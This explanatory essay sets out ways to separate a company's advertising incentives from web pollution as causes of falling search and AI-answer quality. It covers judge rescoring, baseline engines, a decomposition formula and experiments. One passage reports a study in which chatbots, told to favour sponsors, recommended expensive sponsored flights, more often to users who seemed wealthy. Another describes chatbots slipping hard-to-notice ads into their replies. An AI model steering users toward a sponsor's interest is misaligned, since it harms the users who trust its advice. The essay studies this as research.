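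*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested AI graders on essays and found that averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but didn't remove their bias. An upgrade shifted scores by as much as 13% of the scale, and the researchers lost access to one model during the study. Anyone monitoring answer quality can avoid both problems by using a model they can download and keep, but they may eventually want a better one.

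The remedy is to have the current judge rescore stored old answers. This table uses invented results for unsupported claims.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from March | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Answers from September | Not scored | 13.1% |

Comparing the old judge's March score with the new judge's September score shows a rise of 2.1 percentage points. When the same judge scores both months' answers, the rise is only 0.3 points. For a fair comparison, the new judge has to grade the March answers using the pages and answer key saved in March, or it will mark old answers wrong because of later events.

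Rescoring makes the two waves comparable but doesn't show whether the new judge is right. Checking that also requires a fixed set of answers that people have carefully labelled. Li's method has the current judge rescore such a set at regular intervals. A decline in the product can't affect those stored answers, so a change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. When Li secretly replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

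Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test judgements before switching to a new judge. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient overall, a monitor can adjust the scores. If it also ranks answers in a different order, the monitor has to rescore the old answers. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the monitor shouldn't use it.

Human judges also change. They get tired, learn from experience and receive new instructions, as Google's raters have. The monitor can measure these changes in the same way, by mixing old answers into each new batch with the dates hidden.

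### When the test gets harder

Scores can fall even if neither the engine nor the judge changes. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* reports how a simple program that ranks pages by matching words performed in the LongEval exercise, which uses snapshots from the search engine Qwant. On a discounted gain score from 0 to 1, the program got 0.282 in March 2023, 0.293 in May and 0.254 in August. The program hadn't changed, so the 10% fall from March to August must have come from different queries, different pages or the way the organisers judged relevance, which they inferred from users' clicks.

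The scores of more sophisticated programs fell more. One program, which promoted pages that had proved relevant in the past, dropped 29%, from 0.529 to 0.374. It still beat the simple program in August, but by only about half as much as before. The order of the programs hardly changed, so someone who looked only at their ranking would have missed the decline.

In 2026, LongEval added its first task on written answers, which systems generate from retrieved documents. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) describes one entry. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a separate task, which tests searches for scientific papers on three successive snapshots. Both tasks test researchers' own systems, so they can't show whether ChatGPT or Google is getting better. But anyone monitoring those products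 can borrow the idea of an unchanging baseline by running a simple engine on the same queries in every wave, with a stored language model writing the answers.

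## How to separate a company's incentives from a polluted web

Researchers might find that an engine's answers about headphones got worse between one March and the next. That alone wouldn't show whether the company had started to neglect quality or good headphone reviews had become harder to find. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change either the web or the company's system while keeping the other fixed.

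### Splitting a change into two parts

Let Q(W, R) be the average quality of the results for a fixed set of queries. W is the web, meaning all the pages available on a given date. R is the company's system, meaning everything the company controls, from its crawler and ranking software to the ads on the page. With 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later one, the total change is the sum of two parts:

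Q(W₁, R₁) − Q(W₀, R₀) = [Q(W₁, R₀) − Q(W₀, R₀)] + [Q(W₁, R₁) − Q(W₁, R₀)]

Only the web changes in the first bracket, so it measures the web's contribution. The second bracket measures the system's contribution. Both depend on Q(W₁, R₀), the score of the old system on the new web. Users never see the old system's results on the new web, because the company has replaced that system by the time the new web exists.

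The table gives invented scores from 0 to 100.

| | Earlier web (W₀) | Later web (W₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system (R₀) | 70 | 50 |
| Later system (R₁) | 72 | 64 |

Users saw quality fall from 70 to 64. The formula gives 50 − 70 = −20 for the web's part and 64 − 50 = +14 for the system's part. The company improved its system, but not enough to make up for the worse web.

The split is different if the system changes first. The new system adds only 2 points on the earlier web (72 − 70), and the change in the web then takes away 8 (64 − 72). The total is still −6, but the web now accounts for a loss of 8 points instead of 20. This could happen if the new system had a better spam filter, which would help much more on a polluted web than on a clean one.

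Both splits are correct, but they measure the effect of web pollution on different systems. Users would have lost 20 points to pollution if the company had kept its earlier system, and users of the later system lost 8. Researchers should report both figures, because otherwise the company will quote only the 20 and its critics only the 8.

### When the system's part is an incentive effect

A company can make its system worse without gaining anything from it. Suppose a search engine releases an update to demote copied product lists, and the update also demotes a site that really tests headphones because the two kinds of page look alike. The system itself has made the results worse, but the cause is a failed defence against spam. A programming error could have the same effect.

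A positive system's part doesn't clear the company either, because standing still is a low bar. The fairer comparison is with R*, the system that the company would have built if its revenue had not depended on ads:

incentive effect = Q(W₁, R₁) − Q(W₁, R*)

If R* would have scored 68 in the example, the incentive effect is −4, even though the company improved its system by 14 points. Nobody can observe R*, so researchers need a substitute, such as an engine without ads or a group of users whose ads the company has switched off.

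Internal records can also help. The strongest evidence would show that the company launched a change that raised revenue despite knowing it was worse for users. The 2019 emails about undoing the change to Chrome's address bar come close, but they end without a decision.

Researchers have several other ways to approach the problem.

| Design | What it can identify | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
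| Baseline engine on dated copies of the web | How a fixed engine's results change as the pages change | SEO practitioners don't target the baseline |
| Engines with different funding | Whether ad-funded engines decline more on the same web | SEO targets the largest engine, and small ones may buy its results |
| Commercial and other queries, before and after a change | Whether quality falls more where ads earn more | Spam also concentrates where there is money |
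| Ranking updates as events | The short-run effect of one change to the system | Companies choose which changes to announce |
| Browser extensions that randomly hide page elements | How an element affects the people who see it | They can't restore an old ranking or an old web |
| Experiments inside companies | The effect of almost any part of the system | The company decides what to test and publish |

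### Baseline engines and dated copies of the web

Suppose the same simple search engine were run on copies of the web from 2018 and 2026. Any change in its results would have to come from the pages, because the engine would be the same. Bevendorff and colleagues used a baseline engine, ChatNoir, but ran it on a single stored copy of the web, so their comparison can't show a change over time.

Even on a single date, a gap between a baseline and Google has several possible causes. Bevendorff and colleagues gave four explanations, none involving ad revenue, for why ChatNoir returned fewer reviews than the commercial engines. ChatNoir's ranking method may be worse at finding reviews, or its collection may contain fewer of them. SEO practitioners may optimise features of a page that ChatNoir ignores. Google and Bing may also be especially vulnerable to SEO because they are its main targets.

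A baseline therefore understates the pollution that a popular engine faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline's score falls by 3 points over some years and Google's falls by 10. Some or all of the 7-point difference could come from pages that people designed to fool Google alone, so the difference doesn't prove that Google is to blame.

The exercise in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* comes closer to a comparison across dates, because each system stays the same from one snapshot to the next. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) tested five systems this way and treated the test on each later snapshot as an attempt to repeat the earlier result.

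But the queries in these snapshots change along with the pages, so a lower score may only mean that the queries got harder. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (2024) found that the scores, and even which system did best, depended strongly on which parts of the test changed. To isolate the effect of changes in the web, researchers would have to run March's queries on both March's and August's pages and judge the results by the same standard.

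### Engines with different funding

A search engine funded by subscriptions draws on the same web as one funded by ads. If researchers tracked both for several years and only the ad-funded one got worse, its incentives would be a likely cause. But subscription engines are small, and few people optimise pages for them, which could also explain the difference.

Small engines may also get their results from large ones, as Startpage does. Suppose a subscription engine bought its results from Google, and Google let its ranking decline to save money. Both engines would get worse, and researchers might blame the web for Google's choice. Researchers need to know where each engine gets its results before they treat it as independent.

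Comparing search engines that get their results from the same supplier helps answer a narrower question. If two engines show the same organic results and only one shows ads, any difference in how quickly people find what they need probably comes from the ads and layout.

AI companies are funded in different ways too. But ChatGPT and the ad-free Claude also use different models, search systems and instructions, so a gap in quality between them could have many causes besides ads.

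### Commercial queries and sudden changes

If ads make a company careless, quality should fall most for queries that advertisers pay for. Comparing the change in quality between those queries and others removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as stricter raters. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of pollution, because affiliate sites and advertisers want many of the same searchers.

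The two kinds of query may also bring up different sites, so a difference between sites can look like an effect of the query. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) studied ads in outside tools that AI agents use through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Such a tool might search a shop's catalogue and return a list of products for the agent's model to read. The tools clearly disclosed ads in 7.6% of responses to general queries and 16.4% of responses to commercial ones. The gap arose because different tools returned ads for each kind of query. Within each of the 100 tools that responded to both kinds, the type of query made no difference.

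A sudden change in a company's incentives is easier to separate from changes in the web, which happen slowly. ChatGPT's ads reached different countries on different dates in 2026. Researchers could have asked it the same English questions from countries with and without ads, before and after each launch. If quality dropped only where ads had just arrived, it would be hard to blame the web.

This comparison could still miss the most worrying kind of influence. If OpenAI trained a single model for all countries and adjusted it to suit advertisers, answers would change everywhere at once, so countries with ads would look no different from those without.

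Ranking updates are sudden changes to the system. Google's updates usually take up to two weeks to roll out, and the web changes little in that time. But a company is more likely to announce an anti-spam update than a layout change that earns more from ads, so a study of announced updates will tend to make the company's system look good.

An update to one search engine can also change the web for other engines. Bevendorff and colleagues thought Google's updates might have put affiliate spam sites out of business in 2023. If so, the updates affected Bing's users by changing the web that Bing searches.

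### Random assignment

The safest way to isolate the effect of one part of a system is to change that part for randomly chosen users while everyone searches the same web. Agarwal and Sen did this from outside Google with the browser extension that hid AI Overviews.

Researchers could use the same method to hide ads at random and then ask people whether they found what they needed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, points out that browser extensions can test changes that platforms would never try because those changes conflict with business goals. An extension can also reorder results, but it can't easily recover a good page that Google left out, and it can't show what Google would have built with a different business model.

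Companies can randomise far more. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment on a platform where people search for apps to install. Starting in September 2023, the platform randomly assigned 5,057,952 users to six groups. The control group saw one ad per search, and the other groups saw different numbers of ads at the top of the results. All the groups could search the same apps over the same period, so differences between them should come from the number of ads.

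People in the experiment made about 26 million searches and installed almost 16 million apps, but only 2.4% of those installs came from ads. Because these installs are so rare, a small study could easily miss a change in how often people install apps from ads. Outside researchers with a thousand volunteers will therefore struggle to measure effects that a company can see clearly.

Such an experiment doesn't show how the rest of the market would respond. If every user saw more ads, developers who lost free installs might spend more on advertising and less on their apps, so the quality of the apps would change too. Companies also choose which experiments to publish. Google's 2020 test of worse results became public only because of a lawsuit.

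### Swapping the pages behind an AI answer

The two causes are easier to separate in AI answers than in Google's ranking, because anyone can keep a copy of an open model. Researchers could give that model one collection of pages from 2024 and another from 2026, keeping the questions, instructions and search software the same. A difference in the answers would then come from the pages.

Researchers would need to store whole collections of pages. If they saved only the pages that a company's engine retrieved on each date, a change in the engine's ranking would look like a change in the web.

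The test in *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) comes close to this design. The researchers kept the model, the prompt and the search method fixed and enlarged the collection of web pages from one part to seven. They asked 400 questions twice with each collection. Answers from the small and large collections disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of pairs. But 10.9% of pairs disagreed even when the collection stayed the same, so the new pages accounted for only about 10 percentage points.

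Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points because some answers got better while others got worse. With the larger collection, for example, the model went from "unknown" to the right actor on a question about a television character, but from the right spaceship to the wrong one on another question. For 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers from the small collection matched, and so did the two from the large one, but the answer differed between collections. The web's part can therefore be close to zero even when many answers change, so researchers should count gains and losses separately.

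The test measured the effect of more pages, not of pollution, because the larger collection was not a later one. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added the pollution themselves. They took ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written pages one at a time until two-thirds of the pages were AI-written. The same small model wrote every answer. They compared a ranking method that matches keywords with one that uses a language model.

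In one version, the added pages imitated SEO articles. AI-written pages came to fill about 80% of the top ten under both methods, yet accuracy hardly changed, because 67% of the AI-written pages contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the originals. The AI model had combined several original pages to write each new one. The result might be very different if the original sites closed and the model had no good pages to combine.

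In the other version, the added pages contained deliberate errors. This is a real example of the table at the start of the section, with the two ranking methods as the two systems.

| Accuracy of the answers | Original pages | Two-thirds misleading pages |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword ranking | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Language-model ranking | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The misleading pages lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with keyword ranking and by 0.5 points with language-model ranking. So the effect attributed to the web again depends on whether the web or the ranking is changed first, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With language-model ranking, accuracy changed by 2.4 points between two earlier stages, even though almost no misleading pages reached the top ten at either stage.

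The difference was clearer on the results pages, where misleading pages ended up filling 19% of the top ten under keyword ranking and 0.1% under the language model. A keyword baseline would have greatly overstated how exposed the better system was. A baseline can exaggerate the harm from pollution because it is simple, but it also hides some of that harm because it is obscure, and researchers can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

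### Swapping the model

The matching test keeps the pages fixed and changes the model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides a fixed collection of pages, checked by people, for AI agents that do long research tasks, so researchers can change the search software or the model separately and see how each affects the final answer.

*RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions, using retrieved pages damaged in four ways at three levels of severity. The models also answered with undamaged pages and with no pages. The run without pages is useful because a model that does equally well without them has probably learned the answers in training, and damage to the pages will barely affect it.

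Neither test compares a company's earlier and later products. A company can withdraw an old model at any time, and outsiders then lose access to R₀. A newer model is also trained on a newer web, so it may absorb some of the pollution, which the test would count as the system's part.

To study incentives, researchers can keep the pages and the model the same and change who pays. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the original study of sponsored flights, did this by choosing the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. Given the same kind of instruction to favour sponsors, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

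Across the models, the rate was about 64% when details in the request suggested that the user was well off and 49% when they suggested the opposite. The effect of the same commercial pressure can therefore vary greatly with the model and the user. A company that replaced its model but kept the same instructions about sponsors could unintentionally change the size of the incentive effect.

### Turning ads on and off

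The most direct test of a live product would randomly assign users to see ads or not, then compare the answers the two groups get. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) did this on a small scale, with 179 participants and a chatbot its researchers had built. Some versions of the chatbot wrote personalised ads into their replies. Participants struggled to notice the ads, which only slightly lowered the model's scores on standard tests.

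SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that the same query can bring up an ad in one session and none in the next, so researchers can compare ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. But OpenAI's software chooses ads to match the conversation, so the answers beside ads may mention more products even if the ads have no influence on them.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit with 91 simulated accounts, in which lower-income users were more likely to see ads. If the model also adapts its answers to what it knows about a user, simply comparing answers with ads to answers without them will mix the effect of the ad with the effect of the user's profile.

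Comparing free and paid plans doesn't isolate the effect of a company's incentives, because the plan determines both whether users see ads and what quality of service they get.

A better test would use only free accounts. Free users can switch off ads if they accept fewer messages and tools. Researchers could create identical new accounts, switch off ads on a random half, and ask short questions that need none of the missing tools. If the answers differed, that would suggest that being eligible for ads affects the answers, as long as OpenAI uses the same model for both groups. The test would miss any influence OpenAI had already trained into that model.

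### Paid results inside the retrieved pages

Advertisers can also reach an AI answer without paying the AI company. Pouryousef and colleagues sent test queries to public MCP tools and found 226 servers that returned ads, a tiny share of the 101,363 open servers they identified. But only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit "sponsored" label, and almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination.

Most of the ads the researchers could trace came from the tool's operator, usually as affiliate links. If an AI agent recommends headphones from a list of these links, the operator earns the commission and the AI company may earn nothing. In that case, the bias comes from the web. If the AI company takes a share or prefers tools that pay it, its incentives are part of the cause. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone, so a record of the payments is as important as one of the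 text.

### How ad money changes the web

Companies' past choices help shape the web, although the split treats the web and the system as separate. Google sends visitors to other companies' sites and sells ads on them, so it helps decide which pages earn money. The 18 AI-dominated sites that shared one advertising account would have been worth little without ads and visitors.

Search ads can also help fund poor pages. A site can buy visitors cheaply through search ads, then earn more than it spent by showing them display ads or affiliate links. Google earns money from the search ads and may also earn money from the display ads, while the site makes enough to publish more pages of the same kind.

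Advertising also pays for good pages. Xu and colleagues found visible ads on 50.6% of the 61,212 pages that AI Overviews cited. They did not test whether those pages were better or worse than the rest, or identify who sold the ads. Much of the material behind AI answers therefore depends on advertising, so cutting off ad money would hurt careful publishers along with the copiers.

In the invented example, the web's part was −20 with the old system. Suppose it would have been only −12 if the search company's display ads had not paid for copied pages. The other 8 points are web pollution, because they would hurt any engine, but they also result partly from the company's choices. A split between two dates would attribute all 20 points to the web.

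A polluted web can also weaken a search company's incentive to remove the pollution. Poor organic results can push people towards the ads, so the company can gain from pollution it didn't cause.

To estimate the loop, researchers need a change in payments that is unrelated to page quality. If an advertising company stopped paying a certain type of site on a known date, researchers could compare how many new pages of that type appeared before and after, and check whether results changed on search engines whose owners had no part in the decision.

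Researchers also need to distinguish early effects from late ones. If they compared results in Berlin and Boston after Google stopped applying some spam penalties in Europe, a gap in the first weeks would come mostly from Google's rules. After a year, publishers might have responded by producing more borrowed-reputation pages. Those pages could appear in Boston too, so the gap might shrink even as results got worse in both cities.

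### The data a company would have to release

A search company could measure the missing score, Q(W₁, R₀), if it kept a working copy of each year's system and ran it on a sample of the current index. It would have to decide which user data to use, because Google's Navboost relies on recent clicks, and people would have made those clicks on the new system's results. A useful test would run the old software once with its old click data and once with current data, and report both scores.

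The company would also have to save complete results pages for a random sample of queries each year, including the ads, their positions and the pages behind the links. Current raters could then score old and new results by the same rules, separately for each type of query.

Records of launch decisions would provide the best evidence about incentives. For each tested change, the company would release the measured effects on quality and revenue and say whether it launched the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 tested changes lowered quality by a similar small amount, and that the company launched 30 of the 100 that raised revenue but only 5 of the 100 that didn't. That pattern would be hard to explain as error or a failed defence against a polluted web, because mistakes shouldn't favour the changes that make money. The records would still miss ideas that staff never tested because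 they expected those ideas to lose money.

To measure the loop, a regulator would need to know how much each site earns from display advertising and how raters score that site's pages. The regulator could then see whether the money goes mainly to careful publishers or to copiers, and whether the company kept paying sites that its own search team had classed as spam.

For AI answers, the company should add the hidden instructions, all the retrieved pages, and any payment from a shop or tool that the answer mentions, because outside monitors can't reliably see these. It should also keep a random group of users free of ads for a long period and publish their results alongside everyone else's. *Monetizing Intelligence* suggests splitting the growth in ad revenue into more users, more frequent ads, stronger demand from advertisers and higher revenue per ad. It also proposes tracking what each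 plan offers, what it costs, how many ads it shows and when people switch plans. These figures would help show whether a company was earning more by serving people well or by showing them more ads.

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Queries can reveal users' illnesses and debts, and details of a ranking system would help spammers. A company could publish yearly scores and give a regulator or approved researchers access to the rest on secure computers, where they could check the calculations and release only totals. The regulator would also need the power to order new experiments, since a company can decide not to run one if it expects an embarrassing result.
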